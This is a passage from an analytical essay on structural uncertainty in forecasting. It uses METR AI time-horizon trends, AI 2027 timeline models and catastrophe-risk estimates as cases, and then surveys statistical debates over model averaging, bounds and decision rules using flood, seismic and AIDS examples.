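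The interval of 166 to 240 days implies a horizon of 6 to 13 hours, so the outcome was about twice the upper end. That range leaves out error in the starting point, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's horizon, which METR later estimated at 60 minutes, with an interval of 32 to 106 minutes. The November measurement also has error. If that error is as large as METR's for Claude Opus 4.5, a system from late 2025, and all the errors are independent, the 95% interval for the measured horizon is about 3 to 21 hours, which still does not include the outcome.

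The choice of period made more difference. In January 2026, METR (2026) re-estimated the trend with different starting dates and a larger set of tasks. The last column of the table applies each doubling time to the same 20 months, starting from one hour.

| Systems released | Tasks | Doubling time in days (95% interval) | Horizon after 20 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | Original 170 | 196 (162–223) | 9 hours (7–14) |
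| Since 2023 | Original 170 | 165 (129–211) | 13 hours (7–27) |
| Since 2023 | Enlarged 228 | 131 (107–161) | 25 hours (14–52) |
| Since 2024 | Original 170 | 109 | 49 hours |
| Since 2024 | Enlarged 228 | 89 | 118 hours |

With the original tasks, moving the starting date from 2019 to 2024 raises the central forecast from 9 hours to 49. Suppose an analyst weights the three starting dates equally and applies the variance formula to the number of doublings in 20 months. METR gives no interval for the trend since 2024, but even if that interval were twice as wide as the one for the trend since 2023, the choice of starting date would account for about three quarters of the variance.

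Both trends since 2024 overshot, so the newest data did not give the best forecast. Nobody could have made the table's forecasts in March 2025, because the fits include systems released later that year. The 143-day figure from Kwa and colleagues is a fairer comparison, and it gives 19 hours, much closer to the outcome than the headline trend.

Enlarging the task set also mattered, nearly doubling the central forecast based on systems since 2023. METR's estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%, so the trend line became steeper. METR thinks the added tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty.

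The tasks changed again in November, which could explain part of the miss. If the new tasks made horizons look 2.3 times as long as the old tasks would have, the comparable figure would be about 12 hours, inside the original range. But measurements on the old tasks had already pointed to faster growth. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR's page of current measurements, added Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, and *I underestimated AI capabilities again* gives its horizon as about 12 hours. The original doubling-time interval implies about 3 to 4 hours by that month. METR later warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with those tasks.

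*I underestimated AI capabilities again* discusses an earlier forecast that tried to allow for the choice of period. The long-run trend implied somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of 2026. Because recent growth might be faster, the forecast used a higher median of 24 hours, with a 20th percentile of about 15 and an 80th of about 40. The result for Opus 4.6 soon made the forecast look too low, but the November figure of 27 hours was close to the median. One success is weak evidence, especially with new tasks, but it shows that a forecaster could allow for a faster trend without abandoning the older data.

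### What the time horizon can support

The time horizon comes from a statistical model that may have the wrong structure. METR's method assumes that a task's difficulty for an AI rises linearly with the logarithm of the time a person needs to complete it. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, relaxed this assumption using METR's data on 26 AI systems and 228 tasks. They found that difficulty hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes, and rises roughly linearly elsewhere. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

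Two alternative models predicted success on withheld tasks better than a refined version of METR's method on all 12 measures. For some systems, their horizon estimates fell outside METR's 95% intervals. Those intervals included uncertainty from the limited number of tasks and attempts, but not uncertainty about whether the straight line was correct.

Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute the exponential growth. After rescaling, the ability scores from one of their models almost match METR's horizons. METR's chart may therefore track a general ability at software tasks better than it tracks task length. The longest tasks in their data take about 30 hours, so a forecast of when AI will complete month-long tasks must also assume how difficulty rises beyond that point. Nguyen and Fithian see no reason why the straight line must continue.

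The human times are uncertain too. People completed only 5 of the 31 longest tasks in METR's enlarged set under timed conditions, and METR relied on estimates for the rest. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) added uncertainty about human times to the analysis. The intervals for individual horizons widened by 14%, and a systematic error in the times could shift horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. But the doubling time moved by less than 10% in every variation, because an error that multiplies every horizon by the same amount doesn't change the slope. The slope could change if METR had timed stronger professionals on the harder tasks, but ErnestScribbler couldn't test this.

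The length of a horizon also depends on the success rate required. Horizons at 80% success are four to six times shorter than at 50%, though they double at almost the same rate. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) estimated that AI would take two more doublings, or about 14 months, to go from completing a task half the time to completing it 80% of the time. If horizons grew faster, the delay would be shorter.

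The gap between test tasks and ordinary work is also large. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared extrapolated METR horizons with data from inside two AI companies. At 80% success, the extrapolations were 33 times OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times Google's. Some of this difference may depend on whose working time is used to measure the tasks. Kwa and colleagues found that outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as a project's own maintainers to fix the same problems. If the companies measured tasks by the time their own experts need, this could reduce the 33-fold gap to between 2-fold and 7-fold. It wouldn't explain Naam's other finding, that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than the extrapolations did.

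### AI 2027 and faster-than-exponential growth

In April 2025, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI goes from fully automating coding to superintelligence during 2027. One of the timelines models behind the scenario extended METR's trend to estimate when AI would surpass the best human coders. Much of the later dispute was about the shape of that extension.

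An exponential trend has a constant doubling time, but *AI 2027* also gave substantial probability to a curve in which each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. Suppose the horizon is one hour and the first doubling takes seven months. After 20 months, the exponential reaches about 7 hours and the faster curve about 9, and this difference is well within the error of METR's measurements. After 70 months, the exponential reaches about 1,000 hours, while the faster curve reaches infinity. As with the straight line and the exponential in earlier examples, the record is so short that the two curves can barely be distinguished.

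An infinite horizon is not absurd in itself, because an AI system that could do any intellectual task a person can do would have no limit on its horizon, as Kwa and colleagues note. They also expected that if automated AI research changed the trend, it would speed it up. Both are reasons to expect faster growth at some point, but they don't determine how fast the doubling time shrinks.

*A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*, published in June 2025 by a critic who writes as titotal, argued that the faster curve had little theoretical support and fitted the historical data poorly. The curve's form also largely determined the forecast. In the example above, the horizon becomes infinite after 70 months whether it starts at one hour or one minute, because only the first doubling time and the 10% reduction affect that date. A forecaster could vary the starting horizon thousands of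 times and produce an impressive-looking distribution without testing the curve's form, the assumption that mattered most.

For systems released between 2019 and March 2025, METR found that an exponential fitted much better than a straight line or a hyperbolic curve, which reaches infinity at a finite date. METR also rejected a logistic curve, which eventually levels off, because small changes in the data would give very different ceilings. But a better fit to the past doesn't rule out later acceleration. Doubling times have since shortened, as they would under either a faster-than-exponential curve or a single switch to a faster exponential.

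Correcting the *AI 2027* model moved one of its medians from August 2027 to November 2029, according to the team's reply. The team still considered faster-than-exponential growth a serious possibility. The 27-month change is longer than the two-year interval that Kwa and colleagues got by varying their data.

### The AI Futures Model

In December 2025, the group replaced its earlier approach with the AI Futures Model. The new model treats progress as a function of effective compute, meaning computing power adjusted for better algorithms, and includes the effect of automated research on the speed of further progress. It gave later dates than the old model, mainly because the group assumed that AI would speed up research less before fully automating coding.

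One of its milestones is the Automated Coder, a system good enough that an AI company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. To predict when this would arrive, the forecasters first used METR's time horizons to estimate how much effective compute it would require. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) later acknowledged that nobody knew what horizon would be enough, or whether any finite one would be. They also wrote that disagreement over faster-than-exponential growth could lead to "vastly different predictions".

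In the *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) reported that Daniel Kokotajlo's median forecast for the Automated Coder had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, for several reasons. Kokotajlo cut the assumed doubling time from 5.5 months to 4 because METR's enlarged task set showed a faster trend, which newer systems continued. He also reduced the time horizon an Automated Coder would need at 80% success from three years of human work to one. At a constant four-month doubling time, this lower requirement alone would bring the date forward by about six months.

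By August, the forecasters had added two other ways to anchor their forecast, one based on how much AI speeds up programmers and one on revenue. Their dates changed little, and they said they felt "somewhat more confident", but their distributions were still wide. Even Kokotajlo, who expected the fastest progress, gave a 50% chance that AI would be able to replace a company's human researchers before 2029.

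Less than three months later, new evidence fell far into the tail of those distributions. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) led to a large revision, which Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) describe in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past, and guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues inferred from this that AI was multiplying the pace of progress by about 1.7. Even in the August distribution with the fastest progress, the probability of a multiplier that high in November was less than 4%.

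All the forecasters then concluded that AI would probably be able to replace human researchers in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slowed development. They gave chances of 35% to 65% that AI could automate all white-collar work before 2028. Their methods gave dates between February 2027 and mid-2028 for AI being able to replace researchers. However, these methods are not independent, because several use METR's estimate or Anthropic's data.

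The size of the surprise also depends on METR's estimate. METR would not have been surprised by a true speed-up of 1.3 to 3 times. If it were 1.3 times and the same share were due to AI, the multiplier would be only about 1.2. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and METR wrote that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations.

Still, the episode is a warning about relying on wide intervals for dates. A distribution can span many years and still give too little probability to a development three months away if every simulated path comes from a model in which progress accelerates more slowly. Lifland and colleagues considered different parameter values and changes to the model as explanations, but reached no firm conclusion.

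Other forecasts have missed in both directions. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the pace in *AI 2027*, a figure they revised to about 75% in July. But by November, Lifland and colleagues put the acceleration due to AI five months ahead of the scenario. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped*, Todd (2026) reviewed 18 months of predictions and found that superforecasters (people with strong records in forecasting tournaments) and most AI experts underestimated progress, while company leaders slightly overestimated it. So far, *AI 2027* would have served a safety planner who needed warning of fast progress better than the typical forecast.

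### A structural change that lowered estimated risk

Structural uncertainty affects forecasts of harm as well as dates, and allowing for it can lower the estimated risk. *The Race to the End of Humanity* (2023), by a writer who posts on the Effective Altruism Forum as Froolow, examines estimates of the chance that out-of-control AI would cause a catastrophe. Analysts often build these estimates by multiplying the probabilities of successive steps, such as someone building a dangerous system and that system escaping control.

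Froolow changed one assumption in the model, allowing the dangerous system and a method for controlling it to arrive in either order, with uncertain dates for both. If the method comes first, it can prevent the catastrophe. This change reduced the estimated risk by about a third, which would turn a 15% risk into 10%.

The change lowered the central estimate rather than just widening the interval around it. This supports the view that structure matters, but counts against the idea that a single model always understates risk. Froolow complained that people who study AI risk debate the probabilities in their models much more than the models' form. Another reasonable change of form could raise the estimate again. The reduction would also shrink if dangerous systems arrived sooner than the model assumed, because researchers would have less time to solve the control problem.

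### Planning without a reliable date

Toby Ord, who co-wrote *Probing the Improbable*, argues in *Broad Timelines* (2026) that the evidence doesn't justify confidence in any particular date for advanced AI. He thinks people should plan for a broad range of dates instead of "short timelines" or "long timelines". People who plan only for the next three years might neglect work that takes a decade to produce results, such as training researchers or building institutions, and those who plan only for the median date could be unprepared if advanced AI arrives much earlier.

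One reply is that a planner can accept this broad range and still concentrate on its early end, because an early arrival of transformative AI would require preparation now, while a later one would leave time to learn more and change course. Suppose there is a 20% chance of arrival within three years, and a given amount of work now would prevent five times as much harm in that case as in the later ones. Weighted by probability, the early case then offers slightly more benefit (0.2 × 5 = 1, compared with 0.8 × 1 = 0.8). If the work would prevent only three times as much harm, the later cases would offer more (0.8, compared with 0.2 × 3 = 0.6). The disagreement is therefore partly about where effort has the most effect, and widening the distribution of dates doesn't resolve it.

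The RAND Corporation's review, *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), explains why these distributions are hard to test. Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, roughly means AI that can do most economically valuable work at least as well as people. The field has no resolved forecasts of AGI's arrival to use in measuring calibration. METR's trend allows some checks before AGI arrives, but a forecaster could predict task horizons well and still be wrong about AGI.

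Forecasts also vary widely with the definition used. In a survey that Sarma and colleagues cite, the median date for machines that outperform people at every task was 2047, while the median for full automation of labour was 2116. They report that the wording of a question can move the answer by another 10 to 15 years, even with the same definition. A combined interval that ignored these effects would mix disagreement about the future with differences in what people were asked. But Sarma and colleagues also found substantial disagreement among people who used the same definitions and information.

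Surveys, prediction markets and models based on computing power have all moved towards earlier dates. Sarma and colleagues take this agreement as a stronger signal because they consider the methods independent. That independence is doubtful, since people using any of the three methods can respond to the same new AI systems and to each other's forecasts.

Sarma and colleagues recommend using forecasts to choose scenarios to prepare for, rather than planning around one date. They add that a possible arrival within one to four years is a reason for urgency. They also suggest agreeing in advance on observable events that would make planners reconsider, such as AI systems completing software projects that take several weeks. If the horizon kept doubling every 3.6 months, the rate METR reported in November 2026, it would reach 80 hours, or two weeks of full-time work, by about May 2027. AI systems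 would then succeed half the time on METR's tasks of that length, but if Naam is right about the gap, they could reach the same level in ordinary work much later. Planners would therefore need to specify the kind of project and the success rate before they could agree on whether the event had happened.

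## Arguments over what a decision-maker should be shown

Planners can agree that a forecast is very uncertain and still disagree about what forecasters should give them. Sarma and colleagues would use AGI forecasts to choose scenarios to prepare for, while Draper would combine scenarios and models in one distribution. Other statisticians would show the models separately, report only the most cautious one, or report only their average.

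To compare these proposals, suppose a town can hire temporary flood barriers for the season for $2 million. Without them, a river level above 130 cm would do $100 million of damage. Two models fit the river's records equally well, so the town gives each a weight of one half. The low model forecasts a peak of 85 cm and the high model a peak of 115 cm, both with normally distributed errors and a standard deviation of 10 cm. The chance of a flood is about 3 in a million under the low model and 6.7% under the high model, so the combined chance is 3.3%.

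### One combined distribution

The main argument for a combined distribution comes from expected utility, the standard theory of rational choice. A decision-maker who follows it gives each possible outcome a score, averages the scores using the outcomes' probabilities, and picks the action with the highest average. For an action a, an outcome y and a score u:

Σ wᵢ × E[u(a, y) under model i] = E[u(a, y) under the combined distribution]

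The two sides are equal because the score depends only on what happens, not on which model was right. The town therefore only has to compare $2 million with 3.3% of $100 million, which is $3.3 million, so it should hire the barriers. Twenty other models with the same combined distribution would lead to the same choice.

Draper still wanted readers to see each model's own distribution and weight, so that they could judge whether the combined result was sensible. He also wanted software that would let them change the weights and see how the result changed. In the discussion of Draper's paper, Andrew Grieve gave an example from a trial of two nitrate treatments for angina. He plotted the probability of a positive treatment effect for many combinations of prior weights on four models. The plot showed, as a single combined probability would not have, that readers could conclude the effect was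 substantial only if they were very certain in advance that it didn't vary between the two periods of the trial.

Seeing the separate models also helps a decision-maker value further research. Suppose a study could establish which river model is right before the season starts. Half the time the study would identify the low model, and the town could safely skip the barriers. The expected cost would fall from $2 million to $1 million, so the study would be worth up to $1 million. If the same 3.3% chance of a flood had come from one well-established model, the study would be worth nothing because there would be no rival model to rule out. A decision-maker shown only the combined distribution couldn't tell these two situations apart.

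If a report has room for only one model, the most probable one may be a poor choice. David Spiegelhalter reanalysed Darwin's plant data with six error distributions that differed in how fat their tails were. The most probable had a weight of 29%, but one with a weight of 18% gave results more than three times as close to the combined distribution, on his measure of the difference between distributions. The bell curve that Fisher had used was the furthest away of the six.

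### Separate models without probabilities

The statistician David Cox found the arguments for combining models "in general uncompelling". He had chaired a group that forecast AIDS cases in England and Wales, and its 1988 report showed the results of 11 models. Some of the curves rose almost exponentially until 1992, while others were much flatter. The report distinguished random variation, errors in estimated parameters and errors from the choice of model, the last of these being the most important. It then discussed the models' strengths and limits over two pages, without giving them probabilities.

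Cox was certain that a Bayesian calculation should not have replaced those two pages, and doubted that it should even have supplemented them. He asked where the prior probabilities would have come from, and feared "an air of bogus quantification". This worry is serious for a new epidemic, because nobody has a record of how often each kind of model has been right. A weight of 15% can look like a measurement when it is a guess, and a busy reader may rely on it instead of the reasons behind it. Cox accepted that other cases might be different.

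Donnelly replied that forecasters should not present the conclusions of different models without saying how plausible each model is or how well it fits the data. This objection is stronger against a bare chart of 11 curves than against the AIDS report, which discussed the models at length. The chart, which Draper reproduced, also marked one curve as the recommended basis for planning. A health department could have used that curve to set its main budget, but without probabilities it would have struggled to decide how much to spend preparing for the higher curves.

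Donnelly's own example was DNA evidence. Courts want to know the chance that an unrelated person would match the defendant's profile, and analysts often calculate it from assumptions that weak statistical tests have failed to reject. Under various conditions, more uncertainty about this chance makes the defendant's innocence more probable. A single figure that ignores the uncertainty is therefore unfair to the defendant, and jurors can't correct for the omission themselves.

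Draper replied to Cox that statisticians also use judgement to choose the form of an ordinary model, such as a bell curve for the errors, so refusing to assign prior probabilities doesn't avoid the need for judgement. Draper also argued that a statistician can be guilty of "bogus non-quantification". If the statistician hands over a chart and declares that statistics can go no further, the people who must decide have to weigh the models by intuition. A council that spends $2 million on flood barriers to reduce its expected costs is acting as though the high model has a probability of at least 30%.

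### The most cautious reasonable model

Tukey agreed that analysts badly needed to account for uncertainty about the model, but he rejected using probabilities to do it. He complained that listing more narrow models can shrink a combined interval. For example, suppose every model forecasts 100 and has equal weight, but one has a standard deviation of 30 and the others have a standard deviation of 10. The combined 90% interval narrows as more models with the smaller standard deviation are added.

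| Models | 90% interval | Coverage if the wide model is right |
|---|---|---|
| Wide model alone | 51 to 149 | 90% |
| Wide model and 3 narrow ones | 73 to 127 | 62% |
| Wide model and 12 narrow ones | 81 to 119 | 46% |

The nine extra models may add no new evidence. Tukey noted that it is easy to invent models that fit the data and give narrow limits. He would choose a collection of models before seeing the data, then check whether each one makes the data look reasonable. He would drop or adjust any that did not, and use the widest limits from the rest. From the table, he would report 51 to 149 no matter how many narrow models someone added.

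This rule works well if the wide model is a serious possibility and a mistake would have severe consequences. However, it lets whichever model has the widest limits determine the interval, and it is easy to invent a model that fits the data and gives very wide limits, especially for conditions outside the record. In the Challenger analysis, the structure that allowed O-ring erosion to become less likely in extreme cold had a weight of only 6%. If it passed Tukey's test, it could set the lower limit by itself. That limit would then depend on a yes-or-no judgement about a model that the engineering tests made doubtful.

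Draper also argued that a government can't afford to plan for the worst case in every area at once. Suppose 20 towns face the choice in the example, but barriers cost $5 million per town. Under the high model, a town without barriers has an expected loss of $6.7 million, so a town that plans for the worse model would hire them. Together, the 20 towns would spend $100 million to prevent expected damage of $67 million, and the government could have spent the difference on something else.

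That calculation is an average, and it is less reassuring if the same model is right for every town. Expected damage without barriers would then be either close to zero or about $134 million. A government that could not survive the larger loss might reasonably pay more than the average to avoid it.

### The mean or a percentile

Earthquake engineers have had a similar argument about which single number to use. To design a dam or a nuclear power plant, they need to know how often shaking at the site will exceed a given level. Analysts estimate this frequency with a "logic tree". Each branch is a different combination of models and parameter values, with its own weight and its own estimate.

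McGuire, Cornell and Toro (2005), in *The Case for Using Mean Seismic Hazard*, argue that if decision-makers need a single figure, the weighted mean is always better than a percentile of the distribution. They say the mean fits modern interpretations of probability and the way regulators have set safety goals and compared costs with benefits. Norman Abrahamson and Julian Bommer preferred percentiles, which engineers call fractiles.

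A few unlikely branches can dominate the mean, which is one reason to distrust it. Suppose the frequency of dangerous shaking is 1 in 100,000 per year on branches with 80% of the weight, 1 in 10,000 on branches with 15%, and 1 in 500 on branches with 5%. The median is 1 in 100,000 and the 84th percentile is 1 in 10,000. The mean is about 1 in 8,100, higher than either, and four fifths of it comes from the branches with 5% of the weight. Halving their weight would reduce the mean by 40% without changing either percentile.

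OpenSHA's *NSHM23 Hazard Maps*, which present results from the 2023 US national hazard model, come with a warning that outlying branches can dominate the mean. One map shows the percentile at which the mean falls at each location, so users can see where this has happened.

But percentiles depend on how analysts describe their ignorance. Suppose one analyst assumes that a damaging earthquake has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year. Another builds a more detailed model with ten equally likely fault maps, where the chance is 1 in 100 per year on one map and zero on the other nine. The mean is 1 in 1,000 for both, so the two models should lead to the same decision about the coming year. However, the detailed model's median and 84th percentile are both zero, so an engineer who designed for either percentile would ignore the earthquake.

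A mean annual frequency isn't always enough for decisions that cover many years. Over 100 years, the simple model gives a 9.5% chance of at least one damaging earthquake. The detailed model gives only 6.3%, because the chance is zero under nine of its ten maps. An expected-utility maximiser needs the average probability of the outcome that matters, which here is damage at some point in the building's life.

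Percentiles are still useful for planning what to do if the higher estimates turn out to be right. *The Role of Epistemic Uncertainty Estimations in Seismic Safety Decision Making* (Liou and Abrahamson, 2024) suggests that emergency plans could consider how badly shaking at the higher percentiles would damage a structure. A designer could therefore use the mean to set a building's strength and the upper percentiles to decide what the emergency services should prepare for. *Comparison of epistemic uncertainty captured in probabilistic seismic hazard assessments* compares thirty site studies by both the ratio of the mean to the median and the gap between the 16th and 84th percentiles.

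Both sides in this dispute assume that the weights are meaningful. Mulargia, Stark and Geller (2017), in *Why is Probabilistic Seismic Hazard Analysis (PSHA) still used?*, object that nobody has validated the method by objective testing, although governments and companies have relied on it for almost 50 years. They also argue that its assumptions conflict with what is now known about earthquake physics. If they are right, neither a mean nor a percentile deserves much confidence, and Cox's worry about bogus quantification applies to both.

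### Bounds without weights

Charles Manski, an economist at Northwestern University, would avoid weights when the evidence can't support them. *Policy Analysis with Incredible Certitude* (Manski, 2011) criticised exact predictions that depend on unsupported assumptions. One of his categories is "dueling certitudes", in which analysts make different assumptions and confidently reach contradictory conclusions. The non-overlapping intervals for the social cost of carbon from WITCH and FUND are close to this, though they are at least ranges rather than exact predictions.

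*Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories Are Underdetermined* (Manski, 2026) recommends reporting bounds, which contain every value consistent with the data and with assumptions that most people would find credible. Suppose 80% of the people in a survey answer a question, and 60% of them say yes. Before allowing for sampling error, the true share is between 48%, if none of the nonrespondents would have said yes, and 68%, if all of them would have. A larger survey would reduce the sampling error, but it wouldn't narrow the 20-point gap unless a larger share of people answered.

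An analyst can get a single figure of 60% by assuming that the people who didn't answer are like those who did. Stronger assumptions give more precise conclusions that people have less reason to believe, a trade-off Manski calls the law of decreasing credibility. He recommends starting with weak assumptions and showing how much each stronger one narrows the bounds.

Suppose the data on three doctors' patients give bounds on a treatment's survival rate of 40% to 70%, 20% to 60% and 50% to 100%. If the treatment works equally well for all three groups, the true rate must lie within all three ranges, so it is between 50% and 60%. If one doctor's patients were much sicker than the others', that narrow range could be wrong.

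Bounds are less helpful for forecasts than for surveys. All future outcomes are missing, so the data cannot bound next year's oil price without an assumption that links the future to the past. Manski notes that bounds of this kind are also uninformative when the outcome has no upper or lower limit. A forecaster has to decide which models are credible, and the width of the bounds depends on that choice, as it does under Tukey's rule.

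For climate policy, Manski, Alan Sanstad and Stephen DeCanio proposed keeping several credible models separate instead of combining them into one projection. Manski also questions a common argument for averaging, that the average forecast is more accurate than the typical model. This is true by algebra for squared errors, but the average can still be less accurate than one of the models. If two models forecast 95 and 125 and the outcome is 100, their squared errors average 325. The average forecast of 110 has a squared error of only 100, but the first model's is 25. His objection concerns point forecasts, so it doesn't count against using a combined distribution to represent uncertainty.

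### Choosing without trusting the weights

A decision-maker who has bounds or separate models, but no weights, needs another way to choose. One option is maximin, which means choosing the action with the best worst-case result. Manski often uses minimax regret instead. An action's regret is how much worse it does than the best action for the true state of the world, and minimax regret means choosing the action whose largest possible regret is smallest.

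Maximin and minimax regret can lead to different choices. Suppose the survival rate is between 50% and 60% for treatment A, and between 30% and 90% for treatment B. A doctor using maximin picks A, because its lowest possible survival rate is higher. But choosing A could mean losing 40 percentage points of survival (if A's rate is 50% and B's is 90%), while choosing B could mean losing at most 30. A doctor using minimax regret therefore picks B if everyone must get the same treatment. If the patients can be split, the doctor gives B to 57% of them and A to the rest, which reduces the largest possible loss to about 17 points. A single forecast of which treatment is better would give the doctor no reason to split them.

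These rules address what economists call ambiguity, or uncertainty about the probabilities themselves. People who are averse to ambiguity would rather face a known 3.3% chance of a flood than one that could be nearly zero or 6.7%. The combined distribution isn't enough for them, because they need to know how far apart the models are. The rules still assume that one of the listed models or values is right, and Manski acknowledges that they don't cover possibilities nobody has thought of.

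Cerreia–Vioglio, Hansen and colleagues (2025), in *Making Decisions under Model Misspecification*, propose a rule for people who fear that all their models are wrong. Their decision-maker might be setting climate policy with several climate models, each of which simplifies the climate in some way. The rule also considers distributions outside the list, but penalises them for being far from it. An action's value is the lowest possible result of:

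expected utility under p + λ × (distance from p to the nearest listed model)

Here p can be any distribution, and λ sets the size of the penalty. A lower λ means more fear that the models are wrong. If λ is infinite, the rule considers only the listed models and becomes maximin. The most convenient version, which Lars Peter Hansen and Thomas Sargent proposed, uses relative entropy as the distance, a standard measure of how much one distribution differs from another.

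In the flood example, if λ is $100 million and utility is measured in dollars, the worst case for going without barriers starts from the high model and raises its 6.7% chance of a flood to about 16%. That implies an expected loss of $16.3 million, and the penalty offsets $5.4 million of it. The town should therefore treat going without barriers as a sure loss of $10.9 million. The table shows what the town should do at different prices for the barriers.

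| Rule | Barriers cost $2m | $5m | $8m |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected utility, equal weights | Hire | Don't hire | Don't hire |
| Minimax regret | Hire | Don't hire | Don't hire |
| Maximin over the two models | Hire | Hire | Don't hire |
| Fear of misspecification | Hire | Hire | Hire |

Expected utility and minimax regret lead to the same choice here only because the models have equal weights. If the high model's weight fell to 20%, an expected-utility maximiser would no longer hire barriers at $2 million, but someone minimising maximum regret still would, because that rule ignores the weights.

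The rule for misspecification replaces one judgement with another, since someone has to choose λ. Halving it to $50 million would raise the $10.9 million to $17.8 million, and doubling it would reduce the figure to $8.5 million. Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues give axioms that justify the form of the rule, but the decision-maker still has to decide how much to fear misspecification. Their rule nevertheless gives a clear reason to show the separate models, because the town could not apply it if an analyst reported only the combined 3.3%.

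### Objections to showing everything

Some critics think that intervals that reflect all the uncertainty would be too wide to use. In 1954, William Cochran, Frederick Mosteller and Tukey suggested calculating the largest error that missing answers could cause in a survey. Manski reports that Cochran later played down the idea because the results were too large to be useful. In the discussion of Draper's paper, Chris Glasbey and Gavin Gibson described a similar problem with a model for predicting the harm from releasing genetically modified micro-organisms. Its predictions would have been so uncertain that the model was of negligible use.

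Draper responded by asking whether it is worse to widen the bands now or to miss the truth later. Andrew Gelman and Xiao-Li Meng added that the real uncertainty determines a band's width, so statisticians don't choose a wide one to protect themselves. Even a very wide interval can be enough to make a decision. Draper's interval for O-ring erosion at 31°F ran from 0.33 to 1, and every value in it was a strong reason not to launch. The predictions for micro-organisms were different because they apparently included both acceptable and unacceptable harm. A regulator could still have learned from them that the model didn't show the release to be safe, which matters if the law requires proof of safety.

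The objection to invented weights is stronger when the decision depends on their exact values, which it often doesn't. The town should hire barriers for $2 million if the high model has a probability above 30%, so it doesn't matter whether the right figure is 45% or 60%. With more models, an analyst can try many sets of weights and report which ones would change the decision. Draper recommended this kind of check, and suggested averaging over different sets of prior weights if the answer was sensitive to them. But averaging over several sets gives the same result as using their average, so the final figure wouldn't show the sensitivity. A decision-maker needs to know when reasonable weights lead to different decisions.

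A choice of models can also hide value judgements. Manski cites the philosopher Heather Douglas's example of laboratory tests for the effects of dioxins. Too many false positives would lead to excessive regulation, and too many false negatives would leave people exposed, so scientists who decide how much evidence to require also decide which mistake is more acceptable. Deciding how much evidence a model needs to be included involves the same kind of judgement. Under maximin or Tukey's rule, that decision can determine which option is chosen, because a single extra model may become the worst case.

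Manski proposes that society specify what counts as welfare while researchers specify what might be true. This works well for choices such as the discount rate in the social cost of carbon, since a forecaster can show results for several rates and let the government choose. It is harder to keep these roles separate when listing models, since researchers must decide when to stop adding them. They can at least publish the models they rejected and their reasons.

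The most political objection is that opponents of a policy can exploit openly stated doubt. Tobacco companies did this for decades with research on smoking and cancer. Publishing only a narrow interval would give opponents less to quote, but it would mislead everyone else and damage the forecasters' credibility when outcomes fell outside it. Manski (2020), in *The Lure of Incredible Certitude*, concludes that expressing such certainty has appeal only in limited contexts, if at all, and should not be a general practice.

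Doubt about the models does not necessarily favour delay. In the flood example, waiting through the season without barriers has an expected cost of $3.3 million, compared with $2 million for hiring them, even though a critic could truthfully say that one of the two equally good models predicts almost no chance of a flood. The town can hire barriers this year and also pay for a study. For the AIDS forecasts, Draper similarly suggested that a government could start constructing buildings in 1987 that could serve as AIDS hospitals or something else, then look again in 1990, when some of the 11 curves would have become implausible.

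The case for delay is stronger when protection is permanent and expensive. If the town were considering a concrete wall that would last 50 years, it might be worth accepting a year's risk to wait for a study that could show the wall was unnecessary. The critic would then need to show that the study was likely to settle the question soon, and that its value exceeded the expected damage in the meantime.

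### When a wider interval changes the choice

Suppose an agency publishes the average of the two river forecasts, 100 cm, but calculates the interval from a single model's standard deviation of 10 cm. The 90% interval runs from 84 to 116 cm, and the chance of a level above 130 cm is 0.13%. The expected damage is $135,000, so the town would not pay $2 million for barriers. If the agency includes the disagreement between the models, the interval runs from 72 to 128 cm and the expected damage is $3.3 million, so the town would pay for the barriers.

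The wider distribution changes the choice only if the barriers cost between $135,000 and $3.3 million. Whichever distribution it uses, the town should hire them if they cost less than that and not if they cost more. More generally, structural uncertainty matters for a yes-or-no decision when it moves the probability of a bad outcome across the threshold at which protection is worth its cost.

A reader who looked only at the intervals could easily miss this, because both end below 130 cm. Someone who prepared only for the range in the wider interval would wrongly decide that the barriers were unnecessary. The town needs to know the probability of passing its threshold, which a 90% interval doesn't provide.

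The wider distribution can also justify less protection. If the river caused $100 million of damage at 95 cm, including the disagreement between the models would lower the estimated chance of a flood from 69% to 57%. The expected damage would fall from $69 million to $57 million, so barriers that cost $60 million would no longer be worth hiring.

When someone is deciding how much protection to build, such as the height of a flood wall, a wider spread changes the best height only if it changes how much damage the next centimetre is expected to prevent. A forecaster with one client can work this out and report the result. A public agency has many users with different thresholds, from a farmer whose fields flood at 95 cm to a town that floods at 130 cm. If it publishes only an interval or a single recommended level, most of them can't calculate the probability they need. The combined distribution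 gives all of them a starting point, and the separate models' distributions let them check whether their choice depends on the weight given to each model.

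## What people and institutions do with wider intervals

Showing a wider interval helps only if readers notice the extra width and act on it sensibly. Psychologists have tested parts of this, but mostly on students and the public rather than on officials who use forecasts at work. Institutions provide evidence about real users, but when a central bank changes how it presents uncertainty, nobody can observe what would have happened under the old format.

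### The appeal of narrow ranges

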